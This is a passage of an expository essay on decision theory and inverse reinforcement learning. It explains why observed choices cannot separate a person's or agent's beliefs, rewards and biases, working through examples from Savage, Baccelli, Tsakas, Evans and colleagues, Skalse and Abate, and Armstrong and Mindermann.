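The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the problem with Savage in private correspondence that Jacques Drèze later published (Aumann 1987, *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*). His example was a man whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. If the man's life would be very different without her, money may not be worth the same to him in both cases, and his bets on the operation will not show what he expects. In his reply, which Tsakas quotes, Savage admitted that the problem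 was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through four versions of the story. Suppose the husband is a surgeon, and his wife asks a decision theorist to find out from his bets what he really thinks of her chances. If she lives, x dollars are worth x to him. If she dies, their value depends on how he takes it:

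| Value of x dollars to him if she dies | His actual probability that she lives | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| x/2, because he enjoys everything less | 1/2 | He puts her chance of living at 2/3 |
| The same for every x, because nothing matters to him any more | 1/2 | He is certain that she will live |
| √x, because he becomes cautious | 1/2 | His beliefs depend on the size of the prize |
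| −x, because he renounces worldly things | 2/3 | He thinks her death less likely than an impossible event |

A decision theorist can detect the cautious husband by changing the size of the prize. Suppose he can bet either that his wife will die, which has probability 1/2, or that she will live and he will also win a one-in-five draw, which has probability 1/10. He values a prize at the square root of its dollar amount if she dies, and at the full amount if she lives. With a prize of $100, the bets are worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 and 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, so he backs the less likely event. With a prize of $9, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he backs the likelier one. Since the size of the prize can't affect his wife's chances, the switch shows that his choices don't depend on probability alone. The ascetic husband can be detected too, because he would rather win nothing than win money on his wife's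 death.

The husbands in the first two rows meet all of Savage's conditions, so their bets give no such warning. A man for whom money would be worthless if his wife died makes the same bets as a man who thinks her death is impossible. These cases are the dangerous ones because the decision theorist would report a precise but wrong probability, which might lead the wife to agree to the operation.

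Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that one could attribute the same beliefs to everyone who meets Savage's conditions, for instance that all states are equally likely, and explain all the differences between their bets by utility. That would be a perverse way to explain why some people bet on rain and others on sunshine. Setting m to 1 is reasonable for small bets on events the person has no other stake in. It is much less reasonable when the person cares about the event itself, as people usually do when their plans depend on it.

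### Attempts to do without the assumption

In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Edi Karni and David Schmeidler give axioms for preferences in which utility may vary with the event. The probabilities are then not unique, but Karni and Schmeidler offer an economic reason for choosing one set.

In 1983 Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind instead added hypothetical choices in which the researcher supplies the probabilities. Suppose we ask the paralysed man's wife what she would pay for the same $100,000 of cover if the chance that he stays paralysed were 50%. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she would pay up to $50,000. If it is worth three times as much when he recovers, she would pay no more than $25,000. Her answer gives us m, and with m we can work out ρ from her actual decision.

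This method requires the person to imagine holding beliefs that she doesn't hold, and we have to trust her account of what she would then do. Tsakas finds such methods cumbersome. Baccelli argues that the difficulty is unavoidable, because any complete solution has to draw on preferences that go beyond actual choices.

Tsakas's own proposal uses only bets, but on a second event that the person has no reason to care about. Suppose the husband enters a trial that gives him either a new drug or a placebo, with equal probability. His wife knows the odds but not which one he got, and she bets on whether it was the drug. Some of the bets count only if he recovers, and others only if he doesn't. In either case, money is worth the same to her whether he got the drug or the placebo, so m cancels within each group of bets.

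Say her bets imply a probability of 3/4 that he had the drug if he recovers, and of 1/3 if he doesn't. If x is her probability that he recovers, these must average to the known 1/2:

1/2 = (3/4)x + (1/3)(1 − x)

So x = 0.4. By Bayes' theorem, her probability that he recovers on the placebo, and thus without the drug, is (1/4 × 0.4)/(1/2) = 0.2.

This method still assumes something about her utility: once she knows how her husband is, she doesn't care which treatment he had. That would be false if one of the drugs had nasty side effects. Tsakas argues that this assumption is much easier to defend than the assumption that she doesn't care whether he recovers, and that seems right. But the method needs a suitable second event and someone to offer the bets, and an observer with only a record of everyday behaviour has neither.

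### The restaurant she likes less

Savage's assumption would not help with the restaurant example as it stands. It requires an outcome to be worth the same in every state, but dinner at the restaurant can happen only in states where the restaurant is open, so there is no second value to compare u with.

So far the café has always been open. That is why u had to be above 1, and why we could at least be sure that the woman prefers an open restaurant to the café. Now suppose that she may have doubts about both places. Let q_R be her probability that the restaurant is open and q_C her probability that the café is. A closed café, like a closed restaurant, is worth 0 to her. She chooses the restaurant with probability

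P(restaurant) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q_R u − q_C)/σ))

Suppose she is sure that the restaurant is open but thinks the café has only a 0.3 chance of being open. With u = 0.9 and σ = 0.433, the exponent is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.433 = 1.386, so she again eats at the restaurant on 80% of evenings. Here she prefers the café but mostly eats at the restaurant because she expects the café to be shut. If she is wrong, she is spending four evenings out of five at the place she likes less.

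Solving for u gives u = (q_C + 1.386σ)/q_R. So u can be below 1 only if 1.386σ is below 1, which requires σ to be below about 0.72. An analyst who knew that σ was 1, measured in units of the café's worth, could therefore rule out the reversal. If the analyst doesn't know σ, u could be any positive number, and the analyst can conclude from the 80% figure only that she would rather find the restaurant open than closed.

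Baccelli draws a more hopeful conclusion, that choices essentially identify desires even though they leave beliefs open, except in states to which the person is wholly indifferent. This is because rescaling the probabilities and utilities as above multiplies all the utilities in a given state by the same positive number, so outcomes keep their order within each state. The example may seem to contradict this, since in the state where both places are open, the restaurant has a higher utility than the café if u = 2.98 and a lower one if u = 0.9.

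Savage's theory gives the observer far more data than a record of where someone eats, because it assumes that we know the person's preferences between all possible acts, however artificial. These acts include choosing a restaurant voucher that is valid only on evenings when both places are open, or a similar voucher for the café. A woman with u = 2.98 would choose the restaurant voucher more often than not, and a woman with u = 0.9 would more often choose the café voucher. A record of where someone eats contains only two acts, going to the restaurant and going to the café, which aren't enough to determine the order of her preferences.

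### Beliefs that depend on the action

In Savage's theory, a person's choice doesn't affect which state occurs, but in a sequential problem it usually does, because agents often act to change what happens next. The agent then has a separate set of probabilities for each action, which gives the observer more probabilities to adjust.

Baccelli illustrates this with two gambles whose payoffs depend on which of three states occurs. Gamble f pays 49, 25 or 1, and gamble g pays 2, 2 or 32. Here are two people who value the gambles identically:

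| | Probabilities of the three states | Utility of x | Sure amount worth the same as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, taking f | 1/5, 3/5, 1/5 | x | 25 |
| Person 1, taking g | 1/5, 3/5, 1/5 | x | 8 |
| Person 2, taking f | 12/35, 17/35, 6/35 | √x | 25 |
| Person 2, taking g | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | log₂ x | 8 |

Person 2 thinks that taking a gamble makes it more likely to succeed, just as a manager's effort makes a good year more likely. Exerting this influence lowers utility, as effort does, so the utilities vary with the gamble too. The changes in probability and utility cancel exactly. Baccelli shows that beliefs can remain unidentifiable even when people think they can influence events, contrary to what some economists had suggested. Once both probabilities and utilities may vary with the act, choices don't identify desires in any interesting way either.

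Inverse reinforcement learning has the same two degrees of freedom when the reward r(s,a) can depend on the action and the agent's beliefs about what each action leads to are unknown.

### For a sequence of choices, any beliefs fit

With p̂(s′|s,a) for the agent's believed transition probabilities, the inversion formula becomes

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p̂(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Cao and colleagues, whose theorem gives a fitting reward for every choice of V, took the transition probabilities as known. But their proof requires only that the agent plans with the same probabilities that appear in the formula, whether or not they are true. So for any policy that gives every action nonzero probability, any believed transitions and any function V, the formula yields a reward under which a softmax agent with those beliefs follows exactly that policy.

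This agrees with the earlier count of 401 unknowns and 30 equations. The observer can freely choose 371 numbers (the values of V, the belief probabilities and the discount factor), and the policy then determines the rewards.

In this example, an agent starts in state A and can either stay there or try to go to state B. She tries to go 80% of the time and stays 20% of the time. B is absorbing, so once she is there she never leaves and has no choices left. Let σ = 1, γ = 0.9, V(A) = 0 and V(B) = 10, which is equivalent to a reward of 1 per step forever in B. Staying certainly keeps her in A. She believes that trying to go takes her to B with probability b and otherwise leaves her in A.

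The reward for staying is ln 0.2 = −1.61, whatever she believes about going. The reward for going is ln 0.8 − 0.9 × 10b. If she believes that b = 0.9, this is −0.22 − 8.1 = −8.32. If she believes that b = 0.1, it is −0.22 − 0.9 = −1.12.

| Believed chance that going leads to B | Reward for going | Reward for staying | How often she goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −8.32 | −1.61 | 80% |
| 0.1 | −1.12 | −1.61 | 80% |

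With b = 0.9, she dislikes going far more than staying, but goes anyway because she expects it to get her to B. With b = 0.1, she doubts that going will get her there, but she likes it better than staying for its own sake. Her preference switches at b = 0.154, where the rewards for going and staying are equal.

For example, A could be illness, B permanent recovery, and going the act of taking a medicine. A patient who takes the medicine on four days out of five may hate the taste but trust the medicine to work, or she may quite like the taste but have little faith in the medicine. Her doctor can count how often the medicine cures people, but that gives the true value of b, and her choices depend on the value she believes.

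Both explanations have the same V. If that may vary as well, so that we don't know how she feels about B, still more rewards fit:

| Reward per step in B | Reward for going if b = 0.9 | Reward for going if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.32 | −1.12 |
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| −1 | 7.88 | 0.68 |

In the bottom row she dreads B but goes anyway, because she enjoys going so much. In the middle row V is 0 everywhere, so she doesn't care where she ends up and her beliefs make no difference. Beliefs and rewards can compensate for each other only if the agent thinks some states are better than others.

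### Restrictions that make beliefs partly testable

The results in these tables depend on letting the reward for going differ from the reward for staying. Suppose instead we know that rewards depend only on the state, so the agent receives the same reward in A whatever she does. This rules out both explanations of why she goes 80% of the time, because both give going and staying different rewards. Her only possible reason to go more often than she stays is that she expects to be better off afterwards.

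Taking logarithms of the odds, as before, gives

ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.9 × b × (V(B) − V(A))

so b × (V(B) − V(A)) = 1.54. This is a product of a probability and a value again, and we can't separate its factors. With b = 0.9, being in B is worth 1.71 more than being in A, and with b = 0.1 it is worth 15.4 more. But we do learn something. She must think that going has some chance of success, and she must value B above A. The explanation in which she goes for the pleasure of it is gone, and so is the one in which she dreads B.

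We learn more when she has more actions to choose from. Suppose there is a second route from A to B, and the true chance of success is 0.9 for the main route and 0.45 for the second. For each route, the log odds of taking it rather than staying equal 0.9 × (believed chance of success) × (V(B) − V(A)). If she knows the true chances, the log odds for the second route must be half those for the main route. So if she takes the main route four times as often as she stays, she should take the second route twice as often as she stays.

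If she takes both routes equally often and rewards depend only on the state, then she doesn't believe the true chances. Her behaviour would show that she thinks the routes are equally likely to succeed, but not how likely. Only the ratio of her beliefs is identifiable, because success probabilities of 0.9 for both routes and 0.2 for both produce the same choices if V(B) − V(A) is 4.5 times as large in the second case.

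In the world of 10 states and 4 actions, rewards that depend only on the state leave 10 unknown rewards instead of 40. If we assume a particular set of beliefs, such as the true ones, those 10 rewards have to fit the 30 numbers that describe the policy. Most policies will not fit, so the data can refute the assumed beliefs. But the observer can usually find other beliefs that do fit, because there are 360 unknown belief probabilities to adjust. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which state-only rewards are identifiable up to a constant, but those conditions assume that the transitions are known.

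How much such a test is worth depends on whether the restriction is true. It suits a game in which only the final position counts, but walking is tiring and medicine can taste bad. If the restriction is false, the analyst will mistake tastes for beliefs. A man who takes the second route because it runs along the river will appear to think that it is more likely to get him there. (If the analyst knows the rewards from some other source, beliefs become much easier to infer.)

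Restrictions on beliefs can help in the same way. If we assume that a passenger has a single opinion about how punctual the buses are and applies it at every stop, one unknown number replaces hundreds. Again, the data can refute the combination of assumptions but can't show which one to give up.

### Why true beliefs are a strong assumption

Analysts most often restrict the problem by assuming that the agent believes the true transition probabilities. When rewards may depend on the action, no policy can be evidence against this assumption, because the formula gives a reward that fits the policy under any beliefs, including true ones. A perfect fit from a model that assumes true beliefs therefore does not test that assumption.

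If the assumption is false, the error goes into the rewards in a predictable direction. Suppose that the agent actually plans with p̂, and that an analyst uses the true probabilities p with the same V. Subtracting one version of the inversion formula from the other gives

inferred reward − actual reward = γ (Σ p̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) − Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′))

The right-hand side is the discounted value that the agent wrongly expects from the action. The analyst therefore concludes that the agent likes an action when she is only too optimistic about its results, or dislikes it when she is only too pessimistic. If the patient believes that the medicine works with probability 0.9 and the true probability is 0.1, her actual reward for taking it is −8.32, but the analyst will report −1.12. The analyst will conclude that she prefers taking the medicine to not taking it, regardless of whether it works, when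 in fact she strongly dislikes taking it.

The assumption is most plausible where people make the same choice often and soon see the result. A commuter who has taken the same bus for years has a fair idea of when it will arrive. It is least plausible for choices people make once or twice in their lives, such as whether to have an operation or what career to train for. The patient's case is in between. If the medicine works one time in ten, it will fail nine times on average before it cures her, and we would expect her to lose faith in it along the way, which a model with fixed beliefs leaves out.

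Even a well-informed agent may lack the beliefs that the analyst needs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study AI systems whose beliefs about the effects of their decisions match the real effects in the environment where people have observed them. They call such systems grounded. They assume grounding, and think this may be reasonable for a system that has learned by reinforcement in that environment.

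Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The AI knows exactly how often each treatment succeeds, and how often success goes with good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues then write down two causal models that it might have in its memory. The models agree on all of these frequencies, so they lead to the same choices. They differ in what would happen if every patient also took a second drug that made their blood pressure good. One can work out the success rates from the two models:

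| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI chooses treatment 1 for ordinary patients under either model. For patients on the second drug, it chooses treatment 1 under the first model and treatment 0 under the second. So even though we know what the AI wants and whether its beliefs about ordinary patients are true, we can't tell from its choices for ordinary patients what it believes about patients on the second drug.

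The behaviour does narrow the range of possible beliefs. Bellot and colleagues calculate that, for patients on the second drug, the AI's estimate of the success rate of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0 must lie between −40 and +80 percentage points. Without any data, it could lie anywhere between −100 and +100. The narrower range still includes zero, so an observer can't rule out either treatment. They also derive the general condition under which the frequencies rule out a decision. Loosely, the condition is more likely to hold if the situation the intervention creates was already common in the original environment.

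## Models that combine false beliefs, noise and planning biases

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep to meet a deadline and misses it anyway. Presumably the student doesn't enjoy losing sleep over missed deadlines and underestimated how long the work would take, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. But an observer who attributes the miss to noise can't distinguish this from the opposite error, in which the student overestimated the time needed and had wanted to finish even later. A softmax model of choice allows for errors but not for a typical direction of error, so to correct for a bias, the observer needs an agent model that includes it.

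*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that combines softmax noise, false or uncertain beliefs, and a planning bias, the tendency to give in to nearby temptations.

### Temptation as a discounting rule

The bias comes from hyperbolic discounting. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its face value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the agent takes $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 today and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, it changes its mind and takes the $100. An agent with a constant discount factor γ never reverses its plan this way, because each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same fraction.

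An agent that changes its mind may or may not see this coming. Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive agent, which assumes that it will stick to its present plan, from a sophisticated agent, which predicts its own changes of mind. In the notation used so far, both follow

P(a|s,d) ∝ exp(EU(s,a,d)/σ)

EU(s,a,d) = u(s,a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′,a′,d+1)]

where a′ is what the agent expects itself to do next. The naive agent predicts a′ with the delay d + 1, as if its future self would still see things from today's distance. The sophisticated agent predicts a′ with a delay of 0, which is the delay its future self will actually use. An agent that is unsure about the world averages EU over its beliefs, and updates them by Bayes' theorem when it sees something new, such as a closed door.

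Evans and colleagues described an agent by its beliefs, utilities, type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), impatience k and noise level. They gave each of these an independent uniform prior over a bounded range. Their program then applied Bayes' theorem to a grid of combinations to compute a posterior (the updated probabilities) over all five together.

### Two walks to dinner

The test case is a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point than D2, and the short route to the café goes past D2. Alice sets off along the short route to the café, then turns into D2 and eats there. Beth takes a longer route that avoids D2 and eats at the café.

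Both walks look odd. If Alice wanted donuts, D1 was closer, and if Beth wanted the café, there was a shorter way. Temptation explains both. Suppose that D1 is 6 steps from the start, D2 is 7 and the café is 9 by the short route or 11 by the long one. Let donuts be worth 1 and the café 1.8 to both women, with k = 1 and no noise. (These distances and utilities are invented. Evans and colleagues gave each restaurant two utilities, one on arrival and one a step later, which makes some food especially tempting.)

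At the start, the café is worth 1.8/10 = 0.18 to Alice and D1 is worth 1/7 = 0.14, so she sets off for the café. When she is one step from D2, its donuts are worth 1/2 = 0.5 and the café, still three steps away, is worth 1.8/4 = 0.45, so she goes into D2. Beth has the same utilities and impatience but knows she would go into D2 if she walked past it. She therefore chooses between D1 at 0.14, D2 at 0.125 and the café by the long route at 1.8/12 = 0.15, and takes the long route.

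If we don't know k, a range of utilities fits each walk:

| Impatience k | Worth of the café that explains Alice's walk (donuts = 1) | Worth of the café that explains Beth's walk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.27 to 1.33 | none |
| 1 | 1.43 to 2.00 | 1.71 to 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.48 to 2.60 | 1.80 to 2.60 |

The women must like the café more than donuts, or neither would have tried to get there, but not so much more that donuts don't tempt them. The more impatient we assume they are, the more they may like the café. Evans and colleagues found the same relationship between utility and impatience in their posterior.

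And temptation is only one of the candidates:

| | Alice, who ends up in D2 | Beth, who takes the long route |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | She prefers D2 to D1 | She likes a longer walk |
| Temptation | She gave in to it | She avoided it |
| False belief | She didn't know that D1 was open | She thought the noodle shop, which is on her way, was open |
| Error | She took a wrong turn | She took a wrong turn |

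### Which further walks would help

Suppose that after Beth's walk we think the four explanations for her route are equally likely, and that each gives a 90% chance to the route it favours on any later evening. If she takes the long route again in the same conditions, still expecting the noodle shop to be open, this is evidence only against error. The probability of error falls from 25% to 4%, while taste, temptation and false belief each rise to 32%.

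Changing the conditions is much more informative. One evening Beth knows that D2 is closed, and she takes the short route. Temptation and error both predicted this, so they rise to 45% each, while taste and false belief fall to 5% each. The next evening D2 is open again, but a sign at the starting point says that the noodle shop is closed, and she takes the long route. Temptation and taste both predicted this. Multiplying again by 0.9 or 0.1 and rescaling gives temptation 81%, taste 9%, error 9% and false belief 1%.

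Two well-chosen evenings are nearly enough to identify the true explanation, provided that it is one of the four. It may not be, because someone who likes long walks only while D2 is open would have behaved in exactly the same way.

Evans and colleagues ran their full model on three walks in different conditions. The agent ate donuts on two of them and took Beth's long route to the café on the other. A model without temptation infers that the agent prefers donuts, and must treat the walk to the café as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café.

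### Comparison with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested whether such inferences are sensible by asking people to make them from the same maps. This test relies on people being good at judging one another's preferences in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café, and they knew that the agent had accurate information. They rated four explanations of the walk from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation got the highest average rating for Alice, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth.

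The second experiment removed those hints, so the agent might be misinformed and there were no earlier walks. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained Beth's, and the researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". This time temptation ranked below false belief and preference, both in people's answers and in the model.

The table above shows why temptation gets a low score in the model. With k = 1, temptation explains Alice's walk only if the café is worth between 1.43 and 2 times as much as donuts. If the prior draws both utilities independently from the same range, starting at zero, only 10% of draws meet that condition. A simple preference for D2 explains the walk if D2 is the best of D1, D2 and the café, which happens in a third of draws. Evans and colleagues report that the model and the judges agreed on the three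 highest-scoring explanations, but this isn't a demanding test because there were only four categories, one of them "other".

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks and said which food the agent preferred. The café got 54% of the answers, and the model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred it. These figures are weaker evidence for the model than their closeness suggests. The paper reports a margin of 7 percentage points, which includes an even split, and if each person answered once, 7 points is about one standard error and a 95% margin would be twice that. The two percentages also measure different things, a share of people and a degree of belief. If everyone had been 59% sure of the café and given their best guess, the café would have got 100% of the answers. The result does count against the simple rule that people value most what they choose most, since that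 rule predicts a clear majority for donuts.

Even perfect agreement with human judgements would only show that the model explains behaviour the way people do. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and say that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority for later work.

### When the prior does the deciding

The 0.59 depends partly on the prior probability of high noise, which was set before observing the three walks. Evans and colleagues note that the figure rises as they lower this prior. This makes sense, because an agent that rarely errs must have had a reason for its detour.

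When explanations are observationally equivalent, the prior alone determines their relative probabilities. For example, if Beth believed that the noodle shop was closed, her walk is equally probable whether she loves noodles or hates them, so under that belief the posterior for how much she values noodles equals the prior.

The effect is harder to notice when the data do change the posterior. Take the woman who chooses the restaurant over the café on 80% of evenings, and suppose we know that σ is 1. A long enough record then fixes the product of her belief q and her utility u at 2.386, but says nothing more about either. Three analysts start from independent uniform priors with different ranges:

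| Prior range for q | Prior range for u | Posterior median of u | Posterior probability that u is below 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 10 | 4.9 | 64% |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 100 | 15.4 | 25% |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 0 to 10 | 3.0 | 100% |

All three have the same unlimited data and the same agent model. The first two meant their priors to be neutral, but their estimates of u differ by a factor of three because one allowed for larger numbers. The third reports that u lies between 2.8 and 3.2, and all of this precision comes from the assumption about q. Someone who saw only this posterior could not tell it from a precise measurement. Rerunning the inference with a different prior would reveal the dependence on that assumption, because an answer that the data support should hardly change.

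### Impatience or indifference to later outcomes

Discounting adds another confound, because a patient person who cares moderately about a later benefit can make the same choice as an impatient person who cares about it much more. Suppose a woman is exactly undecided about an unpleasant treatment that lowers her utility by 10 now and raises it by B ten steps later. With a constant discount factor γ, this means that γ¹⁰B = 10, so B is 11.1 if γ is 0.99, 28.7 if γ is 0.9 and 93.1 if γ is 0.8.

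Knowing how someone discounts removes this trade-off. But Skalse and Abate (2025) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that if the discounting isn't exponential, knowing it still doesn't let us infer everything we might want to.

Their example is a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Going home has a reward of 0 and ends the episode. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Before buying, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

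A naive agent therefore buys the membership and then goes home, while a sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the resolute agent, which carries out its first plan even if it later prefers not to, so it buys the membership and exercises. With exponential discounting, all three would be ordinary optimal agents.

Now suppose we want to help the agent by working out what it would do if it were patient, with a constant γ of 0.9. For this we need its rewards, and more than one set fits its behaviour:

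| | First set of rewards | Second set of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a membership | −1 | 14 |
| Exercise | −16 | −46 |
| Go home after buying | 0 | −30 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Go home without buying | 0 | 0 |
| Value of buying and exercising at γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | −3.1 |
| Best plan at γ = 0.9 | Buy and exercise | Go home without buying |

The second set lowers both rewards after the purchase by 30, which doesn't affect the choice between them. At the start, the hyperbolic agent gives those rewards half weight because they are one step away, so the purchase looks worse by 15. The second set offsets this by raising the reward for buying by 15. The hyperbolic agent's comparisons all come out as before, so its behaviour is the same, with or without softmax noise. The patient agent, however, gives weight 0.9 to rewards one step away, so it sees a loss of 27 and a gain of 15, and its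 best plan changes.

If γ were 0.5, the loss and the gain would cancel for the patient agent too. Let d(t) be the weight that the observed agent gives to a reward t steps away. Skalse and Abate show more generally that, unless d(1)/d(0) equals γ, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting with γ. The result covers softmax versions of all three types in nearly every episodic environment (one where each episode must end within a fixed number of steps). Roughly, the result holds if the agent's actions affect its chance of reaching at least one state before the episode ends. Unlimited data from the environment don't remove this ambiguity, even if we know the temperature and the discount function.

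This ambiguity is another case of reward shaping. With exponential discounting, shaping was harmless as long as the environment stayed the same, because it didn't change the best policy. If the agent discounts hyperbolically, we can still predict that it will skip the gym, but we can't work out what it would do without the bias, which a helper needs to know. Outside knowledge can resolve the ambiguity. For example, if we were sure that going home is worth 0 both before and after buying, we could rule out the second set of rewards in the table.

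### Chocolate, anchors and six explanations

Evans and colleagues chose which biases their agents might have. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) examines the case where the possible biases are also not fixed in advance.

A woman bids for chocolate in an auction whose rules give her a reason to bid what the chocolate is worth to her. Before each sale the announcer mentions a number, either 60 or 0, and describes the chocolate as "sweet" (milk) or "sour" (dark). Her bids are:

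| Number mentioned | "Sweet" milk chocolate | "Sour" dark chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

The obvious reading is that milk chocolate is worth €40 to her and dark €30, and that the irrelevant number pulls her bid up or down by €10. Psychologists call that pull anchoring. But she might instead enjoy naming prices close to numbers she has just heard, in which case nothing is wrong with her bids. Or perhaps she prefers dark chocolate, and the pleasant word "sweet" adds €10 to her bid while the unpleasant word "sour" takes €10 off. The words, too, might either distort her judgement or truly change how much she enjoys the chocolate. Armstrong counts six combinations with identical bids:

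| Chocolate she prefers, descriptions aside | Effect of the number | Effect of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | Bias | None |
| Milk | Pleasure | None |
| Dark | Bias | Bias |
| Dark | Pleasure | Bias |
| Dark | Bias | Pleasure |
| Dark | Pleasure | Pleasure |

An experiment could separate some of these explanations by letting her choose the number that the announcer mentions. If anchoring is a bias and she knows about it, she might choose the price she already meant to bid, so that the number can't mislead her. If she enjoys matching the number, she should choose 0, so that she can match it with a low bid. If she chooses 40, that looks like a bias, but we could still explain it as a preference by assuming that she also enjoys stating her own valuation when someone asks for a number.

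This explanation seems contrived, but Armstrong replies that it only seems so because we already assume a lot about people, such as that they want more money and see an announcer's number as irrelevant. He thinks these assumptions are true, but that we didn't learn them from the bids.

### Any reward fits, given the right planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove the general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In their model of an agent, a planner p turns a reward R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. The observer knows the environment and the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, and wants to recover p and R.

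The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward. Observing π therefore rules out no rewards, only planners that cannot produce π from any reward.

Watching an optimal agent in more environments narrows down its reward, but it doesn't do so here because the observer could already predict the person's behaviour in every environment.

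Three planner-reward pairs fit any policy, and they matter for the next step of the argument. Evans and colleagues mention a man who smokes every day but wishes he could quit. Here is what each pair would mean for him, next to the explanation most people would give:

| Planner | Reward | What someone who accepts this explanation would do for him |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing, since no outcome matters to him |
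| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 for anything else | Make sure that he goes on smoking |
| Reversed: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 for anything else | Stop him from doing anything he does now |
| Human: plans imperfectly and gives in to temptation | Health and pleasure | Help him quit |

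The greedy planner reproduces π because the action that π prescribes is always the only one with a reward of 1. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward changes nothing, because an agent that seeks the lowest value of −R does the same as one that seeks the highest value of R. (The negative temperatures of the softmax section were a case of this.)

### Would simplicity exclude the absurd explanations?

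When several theories fit the same data, scientists prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule, Occam's razor, does not eliminate the explanations in the first three rows. They measure an explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

A program that produces the simplest planner-reward pair fitting the behaviour needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce the policy. A few more instructions, such as "ignore the reward and return this policy" or "reward 1 for following this policy", turn the policy into each of the degenerate pairs. So the shortest program for each degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest pair. The proof needs a programming language in which these instructions are short. One could design a language in which the human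 explanation has a one-character name, but that would build the answer into the language.

The argument that the razor favours the wrong explanation also requires the human explanation to be clearly longer than the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this but don't prove it. They argue that a sensible account of someone's biases contains a huge amount of detail, such as why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that nobody has found a simple method for separating biases from wants in thousands of years of thinking about rationality.

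These arguments show that the human explanation is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. The proof leaves open the possibility that the shortest program reproducing the smoker's behaviour has to work out his goals first and then his flawed plans. In that case, the human pair would be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs, which start from the finished policy, would each be a few instructions longer. Under the usual simplicity prior, every extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less likely.

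The conjecture is still plausible. It would be surprising if brains contained a single well-defined reward and a single well-defined planner. If the shortest account of behaviour describes neurons, dividing that account into wants and mistakes requires further information. But the case against Occam's razor is weaker here than the paper's title suggests.

The argument against relying on simplicity is strongest for the reversed explanations. Whatever the true planner and reward are, reversing both signs gives a pair of almost the same length, so simplicity gives little reason to think that people seek what they want rather than what they hate. One short assumption, that people do better than chance at getting what they want, would rule out the reversed pairs. The other degenerate pairs are harder to rule out individually because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, an agent could follow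 the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy one in the rest, which gives new pairs that are nearly as simple. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either.

### What people know about people

Nobody seriously believes that the smoker wants nothing, or that he hates everything he does. Armstrong and Mindermann don't dispute that we can often tell what others want. They conclude that we must be relying on normative assumptions, their term for shared ideas about which rewards are likely and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't provide these assumptions. In Bayesian terms, the probability of behaviour given a reward is undefined without a prior over planners.

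People do share many of these ideas. *Three anchorings*, an online essay, says that almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias, and that nobody argues people really value naming prices close to numbers they have just heard. But the agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known decision problem, and some changed their answer after hearing an argument.

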